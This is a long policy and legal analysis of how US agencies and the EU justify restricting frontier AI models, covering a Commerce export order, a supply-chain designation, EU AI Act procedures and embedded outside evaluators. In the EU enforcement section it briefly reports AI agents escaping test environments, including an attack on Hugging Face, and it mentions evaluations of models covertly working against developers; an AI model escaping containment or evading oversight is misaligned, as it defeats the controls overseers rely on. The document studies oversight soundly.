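The public first learned of the order from Anthropic. Commerce had sent it as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license. Reporters later saw copies. According to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick gave no basis for the need for restrictions. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both accounts can be right, because he could name the risk that the regulation requires without giving evidence for it.

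On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the factual basis, the technical tests and the names of those who ran them. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would lead the department to lift the order.

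Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), partly explained the order at a House hearing in July. Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the order reflected "our evaluation of the risks". According to S&P Global (2026), when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, which is in another part of the department.

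The center may well have produced a careful assessment, but later posts and testimony are not a record of what Lutnick had in front of him on June 12.

### The six questions

Commerce applied the legal standard of an "unacceptable risk" that the models would reach a military intelligence user in a country of concern. It did not say what level of hacking ability creates that risk, so another developer could not tell whether its own model would meet the standard. It also did not publish a test for lifting the order. Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

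The Commerce Department disclosed no evidence, and Londoño reports that it gave its justification verbally. Its stated reason also doesn't explain the order's scope well. The risk concerned the intelligence services of a few countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including engineers at Anthropic. The department could have argued that a narrower order would not work because a foreign spy can easily open an account in a friendly country. That argument is reasonable, though a spy could also use an American's account. The reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards also does not explain why the order included Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had given only to selected partners.

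Commerce did not address the main evidence against its order. If other public models could find the same flaws, blocking Fable 5 would deny a foreign service very little. A Cato Institute commentary argued that if advanced cyber ability justified the order, other developers should have received letters too. Commerce could have replied that a method that found minor flaws in one demonstration might find serious ones in skilled hands. The dispute is factual, and even a short statement comparing Fable 5 with its rivals would have helped settle it.

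The White House also reportedly made a request to Anthropic's rival OpenAI, which then delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6. The government did not publicly explain why OpenAI received a request before its release while Anthropic received an order after its own.

Commerce also did not explain two apparent changes of position. If officials approved Fable 5 before June 9, they reversed themselves within days. A new discovery about the safeguards would be a good reason to do so, and Commerce needed only to say that there was one. The other apparent change concerns the law. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Customers use Anthropic's models remotely. Mayer Brown notes that companies had relied widely on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website. Under *FCC v. Fox*, an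 agency would owe such companies a fuller explanation.

The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February, so some suspicion about its motive is natural. But no public document shows that Lutnick's stated reason was false, and Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave his concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis. The order may have been right, but Commerce has not shown that it was, and it has given even a lenient reviewer almost no reasoning to assess.

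### What the export law exempts

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b), a regulation on military intelligence users. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the interim controls power before. The law firm Mayer Brown considered it novel to treat a model itself as a controlled item and access to it as an export. The firm pointed out that a bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security authority over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

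Anthropic could ordinarily have sued under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and asked a court to apply *State Farm*. But section 4821 of title 50, part of the export law, exempts actions under that law from the 1946 Act's provisions on rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review. A court therefore cannot use the 1946 Act to set aside an export order for being arbitrary or badly explained.

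The exemption does not remove the export law's own requirements. The members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the law's interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler said there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter does not require one. But he was comparing such letters with license applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review, so his answer does not fully settle whether Commerce could skip the process for identifying the technology.

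Courts can also still hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress must say so clearly if it wants to stop them. Anthropic could have argued, for example, that the government owed it notice and a chance to respond. A plaintiff can also claim that officials exceeded their legal powers. A federal appeals court recognized both kinds of claim in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), under an older export law with a similar exemption. But the Supreme Court allows the second kind only in very narrow circumstances, and a judge hearing one would decide whether Commerce had the power to act, not whether it had good reasons.

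Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on June 23 (The Next Web, 2026). It claimed that the order went beyond what the export law allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which gave the company most of what it wanted from the court.

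The government can argue that such a case is then moot, meaning that nothing is left to decide. It argued this in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023), a case about files for 3-D printed guns, after the State Department had stopped regulating the files' export. Courts make an exception for short-lived actions that the same plaintiff can expect to face again. Kessler may have helped future plaintiffs use this exception when he told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing scheme that the president had set up by executive order ten days before the letter.

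Londoño thinks this arrangement is worse than a formal licensing agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which he also dislikes. Such an agency must at least decide on technical grounds and allow appeals. The comparison is fair on procedure, but a slow agency could keep many harmless models off the market for longer than 18 days.

### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic's other dispute with the government shows what can be learned when a court can examine an agency's reasons. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to permit its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a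 supply-chain risk. The alleged danger was that Anthropic might sabotage or disable Claude. Hegseth did not claim that Claude had become too powerful, so this was not a capability finding.

Hegseth made two designations, under different statutes. Anthropic challenged the first, made under section 3252 of title 10, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on August 27, 2026, the judge called the record "slim." The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

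Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might put hidden flaws into a future version. The court answered that the department tests each version and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The only remaining difference was the government's claim that it could not trust Anthropic, because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

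The court applied *State Farm* and found the designation arbitrary. The statute requires the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures, but he had only asserted that there were none. The regulations also call for a risk assessment by the department's intelligence under secretary, a different official from Michael. The court also relied on the census case to find that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. On March 4, two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael had emailed its chief executive about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Bolinder had doubted that the Supreme Court would again reject an explanation as a pretext, but the evidence here was unusually direct.

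The court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied the company due process. The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to reject Anthropic's challenge to the second designation, made under section 4713 of title 41. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*). The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Section 4713 covers the risk that somebody may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the court held that such manipulation need not be malicious.

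The judges also disagreed with the California court about the evidence, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. They thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory supply altered updates. They found that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's speech. They also excused the lack of advance notice on grounds of urgency, since war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

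The argument about updates is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because every developer could alter the next version of its model. The majority could answer that only Anthropic had insisted on limits the department rejected, but stating limits openly in a contract is little evidence that a supplier would secretly tamper with its product. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

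On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California ruling blocks only the first designation. The second remains in force, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) explains, so defense contractors still have to comply with it.

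### Urgency and secret evidence

The government's best defense of the Fable 5 order is that it had no time to write reasons. Once people know a way around a public model's safeguards, foreign hackers could be using it within hours, and an order issued after a month of public comment would come too late. Commerce might also be unable to publish its evidence safely, if that evidence includes intelligence about the hackers or details of the bypass. Judges also have good reason to be wary of second-guessing officials on national security. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the supply-chain designation, it weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war.

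This is a strong case for letting officials act before they explain, but it does little to justify never explaining. The immediate danger had passed once Anthropic turned the models off on June 12, and officials could have written their reasons while they were meeting with the company. A statute could let the government stop access at once but require it to state in writing, within perhaps a week, the reasons officials had when they acted. Even a short delay creates a problem, because a company may sue before it receives the government's determination. In the supply-chain case, Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received Hegseth's March 3 determination only on March 19, ten days after it had sued.

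Courts can also review decisions that rest on secret evidence. When the State Department designates a foreign terrorist organization, the law lets the government show classified evidence to the judges without showing it to the organization. The D.C. Circuit has still required the government to give notice, disclose the unclassified evidence and allow a written reply before such a designation, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency. In August 2026 the court applied the same rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company.

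In a closed review, a developer cannot correct a technical mistake in evidence it never sees. Michael's memo contained such a mistake. Anthropic's engineers could have corrected it quickly, but a judge who saw only the memo might have believed it. So the government should keep secret only what it must, and a developer usually needs to see the technical claims about its own model.

A statute could also make emergency orders expire. When a federal judge issues a restraining order without hearing the other side, it lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. Under that rule, the Fable 5 order would have expired on June 26 unless Commerce had justified an extension. Lutnick instead wrote that day that the remaining restrictions would stay in effect "until further notice". Officials could renew an order with a stock phrase, like Hegseth's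 assertion that no less intrusive measure was available, so expiry works only if somebody checks the reasons for renewal.

### How high a bar for blocking a model

By autumn the Frontier Act was before Congress, and a draft bill by Anthropic had leaked. Mowshowitz described the draft as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

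Nathan Calvin of Encode criticized Anthropic's draft for seeming to create "an enormously high bar" before the executive branch could block a model's development or deployment. In reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the draft better but defended its overall record, according to Mowshowitz's summary. He pointed out that he had called in June for the government to have the power to block releases, when few others did. Anthropic had taken the same position in its statement on the Fable 5 order, which asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

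Calvin's worry is serious, because the evidence about dangerous abilities is often inconclusive. For example, a pause that costs $500 million and would avert a $10 billion attack breaks even at a 5% chance that the model is as dangerous as officials fear. A law that required officials to show that the danger was more likely than not would forbid the pause even when a chance between 5% and 50% made it worthwhile. What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra in early August would not have met that standard, but the company took precautions anyway.

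A low bar, by contrast, would make it easy for officials to block models. After the supply-chain designation, a developer can reasonably fear that they would use this power against a company that had criticized them. Amodei's company also has a commercial interest in a high bar, which is a reason to read its draft closely, but the fear is still reasonable.

The law could resolve part of this conflict by setting separate standards for how much officials must prove and how much they must explain. For example, it could let them stop a model for two weeks based on a modest but stated probability of serious harm, and require stronger evidence for each extension. They would have to say on the first day which ability concerned them, and soon afterward how the model compared with others on the market. Commerce could probably have met that requirement for Fable 5 if it had done the evaluation Kessler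 described.

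## The EU AI Act: reasons owed by the developer and by the Commission

If the European Commission, the EU's executive, had ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, it would have owed the company written reasons. It has no exemption like the one that protected the US Commerce Department. The EU's AI Act also requires reasons from developers. A developer whose model passes a set amount of computing power can argue that the model is an exception. If it isn't, the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, and most leading developers have agreed to explain in writing why they consider those risks acceptable. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, but by early December the Commission did not appear to have published a decision that would let readers judge its own reasons.

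### A threshold measured in computing power

The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or harm to things like public health and security. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

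High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data.

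A developer can calculate the computing power used for training before training starts, so it can tell whether the presumption applies without arguing over ambiguous biology tests. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability, which is one reason to let developers contest the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call computing power "an imperfect proxy".

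The EU definition also depends on how capable other models are, whereas OpenAI's 2021 baseline is fixed. A model can fall out of the EU class because better models have appeared, even though it is as useful to an attacker as before. The Commission expects the required level of ability to rise over time, and it can also change the 10^25 figure.

The Commission can designate a model that falls below that figure. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the computing power used for training. The other criteria are the kinds of input and output the model handles, its test results and autonomy, and how many businesses and individuals use it. The annex does not weight these criteria, so a designation would depend on judgment, much as OpenAI's "holistic" findings do.

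### An invented model goes through Article 52

Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens of training data. Training it would take about 2 × 10^25 operations (6 × 200 billion × 16.7 trillion), twice the threshold. The company commits the computing power on March 1, 2027.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after learning that the model will meet the threshold. Its deadline is therefore March 15, probably before training has begun. It reports the estimate to two significant figures, as 2.0 x 10^25, and describes how it arrived at the number.

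With the notification, the company may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception, and it bears the burden of producing evidence. For example, it could argue, based on smaller models it has trained, that the model will probably score 55% on a hard science test on which the best models score 90%. The Commission strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's architecture, training methods and expected use of tools.

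The company might also argue that its filters will block dangerous answers. The European Commission's view is that this cannot take a model out of the class, because the risk still exists and the developer still has to manage it. The Commission thus considers what a model can do separately from how well its safeguards work.

The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer whose model is at 2 x 10^25 has an easier case than one whose model is at 50 x 10^25. The word "manifestly" is in the guidelines but not in Article 52, so a rejected developer could argue that the Commission had made the test harder than the law does. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

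The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, does use that word in a similar procedure. The test is strict, but in September 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser. It rejected those of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the EU's General Court upheld the rejection in July 2024.

If the Commission intends to reject the company's arguments, the company has the right to see a draft of the decision, reply to it and access the Commission's file. The final decision will include reasons. While the Commission decides, the company still has to meet the extra duties, which removes much of the incentive to file weak arguments just to gain time.

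If the Commission accepts the arguments on June 1, the duties end when it informs the company. If further training in August then raises the science score from 55% to 85%, the company must notify the Commission again, because the facts behind the acceptance have substantially changed. The Commission treats the improved version as the same model and can replace its acceptance with a rejection.

The Commission could also designate the model under Annex XIII, on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. If it did so on October 1, 2027, the company could not ask for reassessment until April 1, 2028. The request would have to give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that had arisen since the designation. If the Commission confirmed the designation on June 1, the company could not ask again until December 1.

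Because a model's abilities rarely shrink, the six-month delay matters mainly when the rest of the field has overtaken the model. Under Article 52, only developers whose models the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can request reassessment. A company whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and whose arguments the Commission has rejected, can instead ask the General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months.

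### What the Commission owes in return

The Commission's duty to give reasons is older than the AI Act. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires every legal act of the EU to state the reasons on which it is based. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a right to good administration, which includes impartial treatment, a hearing before an unfavorable decision, access to one's file and a statement of reasons. These duties bind public bodies, so a developer's duty to give reasons has to come from the AI Act or from a promise it has made.

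The leading case on technical decisions is *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90), from 1991. The university had imported a scanning electron microscope from Japan. Scientific instruments were exempt from customs duty if no manufacturer in the European Community made an equivalent, and the Commission decided that one did. It relied on a group of experts from the member states, whose opinions it had always followed.

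The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needs room for judgment on complex technical questions. It held that this makes procedural guarantees even more important, and that the Commission must "examine carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the individual case". The Court found the decision invalid because nothing showed that the experts knew enough about the fields in which the university would use the microscope, such as chemistry and biology, the university had no chance to put its case to them, and the Commission's written reasons were inadequate.

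The case would closely fit a dispute under Article 52. If AI Office staff rejected a developer's argument that its model was weak in biology without involving anyone qualified to judge biological tests, the developer could challenge the decision on that ground without proving that its model was safe. American judges applying hard-look review also give an agency credit for using its expertise, but they less often ask whether the particular advisers were qualified.

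EU judges normally ask whether the Commission made a "manifest error of assessment". In practice this test can be close to hard-look review, though it sounds more lenient. *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) concerned a merger that the Commission had blocked because of how it expected the merged company to behave. The Court of Justice said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete. They must also check whether it can support the conclusion, much as the US Supreme Court did in *State Farm*.

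EU courts treat missing reasons and wrong reasons as separate faults. The Commission can lose a case because it explained its decision too little, even if it had good reasons, and as in *Chenery*, it generally can't give those reasons for the first time in court. When the Commission fines an AI developer, judges have more power than in hard-look review because they can cancel, reduce or increase the fine themselves.

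How much the Commission has to write depends on the context. A short statement can be enough for a company that already knows the background, though it could mean little to an outsider. A developer that has spent months in talks with the AI Office will know a lot of that background.

EU case law also limits precautionary decisions. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a company challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. Member states feared that it would make bacteria resistant to human medicines, but a scientific committee thought the evidence did not justify a ban. The court upheld the ban, ruling that the authorities could act before the danger was certain and could depart from their advisers if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. But they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. By that standard, the Commission could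 restrict a model on evidence like OpenAI's early tests of Astra, but it would have to describe the evidence, which OpenAI did not do in August.

### The Model Report

Once a model is in the class, its developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks, but the Act contains few details about how. Most leading developers rely on the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but under Article 55, reproduced in *General-purpose AI models*, a developer that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a European standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of compliance.

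The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to define tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and to assess four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The EU threshold based on computing power determines which developers have to document the tier their model has reached, but each developer still decides the tier itself.

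That documentation is the Model Report. A signatory must include:

- a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, with the safety margins it has allowed;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- how it decided to go ahead, including any part that outsiders played;
- the results of its risk assessment and tests, with random samples of what the model produced;
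- the reports of external evaluators, if there are any, or an explanation of why there were none.

These requirements address several faults in the earlier cases. OpenAI never published the scores that would have changed its conclusion about o3. Under the second requirement, a developer must tell the AI Office in advance what would undermine its argument. For example, it might write that its case depends on novices being unable to do laboratory work even with the model's help, and that a trial showing that they can would defeat it. If the developer later has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, it must update the report.

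The random samples let a reader check whether the model really failed a test or refused to answer, but not whether the developer chose the right test.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip this for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. It can also skip this if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

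Stein-Perlman's objection about Claude Sonnet 4 also applies to the first exception, though the Code partly addresses it. The developer must already have shown that the older model's risks were acceptable, and the new model must not score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks. But if the older model's assessment was wrong, the exception allows the same mistake to be repeated for the new model without a new external test.

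The second exception is harder to defend for a large company. A small developer may well fail to find a laboratory that can test for biological uplift. A company that spends billions on training could pay enough to bring new evaluators into the market, so the AI Office should be skeptical if such a company claims it found none.

### What the public sees

The developer normally sends the Model Report to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the EU market. It may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report first. It may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it, but the public is entitled to much less information.

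| Document | Who receives the full version | What the public must get |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's notification and arguments under Article 52 | The Commission | Nothing |
| Commission's decision on those arguments | The developer | Nothing under Article 52 |
| List of models with systemic risk | Everyone, apart from confidential information | The list |
| Model Report | The AI Office | A summary, if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
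| Report of a serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing |

In the summary, a signatory must describe its results and safeguards in general terms, but it can leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish the justification, which readers would need in order to judge whether the reasons support the finding. A developer could give the AI Office a complete argument and publish a summary no better than the biology section of the o3 card.

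It makes sense to show the regulator more than the public, because the AI Office can read details about pathogens or security flaws without spreading them. This avoids many of the redaction problems in Anthropic's Risk Reports. But outsiders then have to trust that the office reads the reports critically, and the office doesn't have to publish its assessment of them.

Another problem is that a mistaken finding that a model is an exception could escape review. A company has a strong incentive to challenge the Commission's reasons in court if its arguments are rejected, but not if they are accepted, and no one else receives those reasons. Competitors and advocacy groups may never see the decision, and EU law makes it difficult for them to challenge a decision addressed to someone else.

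### Four months of enforcement

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Commission says its AI Office held technical talks with developers about compliance during that year. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

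The AI Office began by requesting information from developers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, a Saturday. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

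Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring of models after release, and the Commission did not name its recipients. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, so the Commission owes a developer some explanation even when it only requests information.

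Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies had replied by November 9 and that the AI Office was still analyzing the answers. Three days earlier, the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments, including the attack on Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission did not have the full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen said that investigations were possible.

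According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments after the incidents. This is the right question under the Code. If a company justified accepting a model's risks partly by its ability to contain the model in tests, an escape undermines that justification, and the company should have updated its Model Report. Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published such an update.

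As of early December 2026, the Commission also did not appear to have published any designation under Annex XIII, any decision on a developer's claim to be an exception, or any fine on a developer of a general-purpose model. It did not appear to have published a list of models with systemic risk either, although Article 52 requires it to do so and to keep the list up to date. Developers may have submitted arguments in private, and the Commission may have answered them well. Four months is a short time for a formal investigation. The list's apparent absence is harder to excuse, because developers have had to notify the Commission of such models since August 2025 and a list of names requires little analysis.

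A regulation that took effect on August 10 sets out the procedure for tougher measures, including how the Commission chooses independent experts to evaluate models and how it conducts cases that may lead to fines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation provides for written replies to the Commission's preliminary findings and for access to the file. The Munich university lacked protections of this kind.

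### Too much disclosure, or too little checking

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that some requirements could expose trade secrets. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also signed, while Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the safety and security chapter (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

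Kaplan has a point about uncertainty, since the Code is more specific than the Act and no court has ruled on how far the Act's own duties go. But Meta still faces uncertainty if it refuses to sign, because it must show that its own methods are adequate with less guidance about what the Commission will accept. Walker's worry is also reasonable, because a full Model Report would be valuable to a competitor. However, the AI Office has to keep the report confidential, and the public summary can omit commercial secrets. The remaining risk is a leak, which is a reason for good security at the AI Office more than for a less detailed report.

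The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, has also criticized the Commission for doing too little. Soares quotes it as calling Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "silence". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had signed a letter urging the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted regulators to focus on the few developers with the most capable models.

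In November, three AI policy organizations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines or removal from the market where necessary.

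This criticism applies even to the simplest part of the system. If the invented company reported only half its training data, its estimate would fall from 2 x 10^25 to 1 x 10^25, and it could claim not to have exceeded the threshold. The AI Office could demand documents or evaluate the model, but it would first need a reason to doubt the estimate. Mätzler reports that the office has opened a whistleblower channel. A fine for misleading answers also gives a company some reason to be honest.

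Checking for honesty would not be enough, though. Virkkunen said that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A developer could therefore send the AI Office a Model Report that was sincere and well argued but wrong. Anthropic's February Risk Report was wrong in this way because the company didn't know that its filters were off for contractors. To find such errors, the AI Office would have to test the model and inspect the safeguards. Article 92 gives it the power to do so, but the Commission has not yet used that power publicly.

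## Outside reviewers: embedded evaluators and audit laws

The EU's AI Office can inspect a developer's models but has not publicly done so. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began inviting in inspectors they had chosen themselves. Dario Amodei proposed this in his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models, including during training. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

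People who can read a company's internal discussions are well placed to judge whether it had good reasons for a threshold determination, though Amodei did not list such determinations among the evaluators' jobs.

### METR and SecureBio inside Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR this kind of access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues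 who work on alignment risks.

METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has waived the right to block them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. METR seems to have negotiated well, given that Reuters had reported only days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

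The categories may be wider than the word "narrowly" suggests. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to the summary Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic had redacted some of the key findings behind METR's conclusions about risk. If the new terms governed that study, the categories are wide enough to cover some of the most important evidence.

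Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest tier. Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without Anthropic's approval, but those in the middle tier get less access. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that wrote the virology questions used on o3, is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

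That chapter covers the threshold that Anthropic reworded in May and the contractors whose chats ran without filters. So the reviewer with the least access must assess one of the most disputed findings. A narrow review can test whether the new threshold makes sense and whether the evidence supports "not crossed", but it is much less likely to find another platform that Anthropic forgot to mention.

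The publication terms are also hard to reconcile with SecureBio's own rules. In its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio says that it publishes an independent report alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Under the lowest tier, Anthropic could refuse permission to publish that report. Some control is reasonable in biology, where a careless sentence could help an attacker, but a right to redact would address that risk as well as a veto does.

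### Has OpenAI matched the pledge?

OpenAI announced its program on November 16 and signed agreements with four organizations. It promised access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible, "based on what each evaluation needs" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Mowshowitz gives most of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

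| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One training run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
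| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These investigations are useful, but the evaluators do not have employee-like access. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

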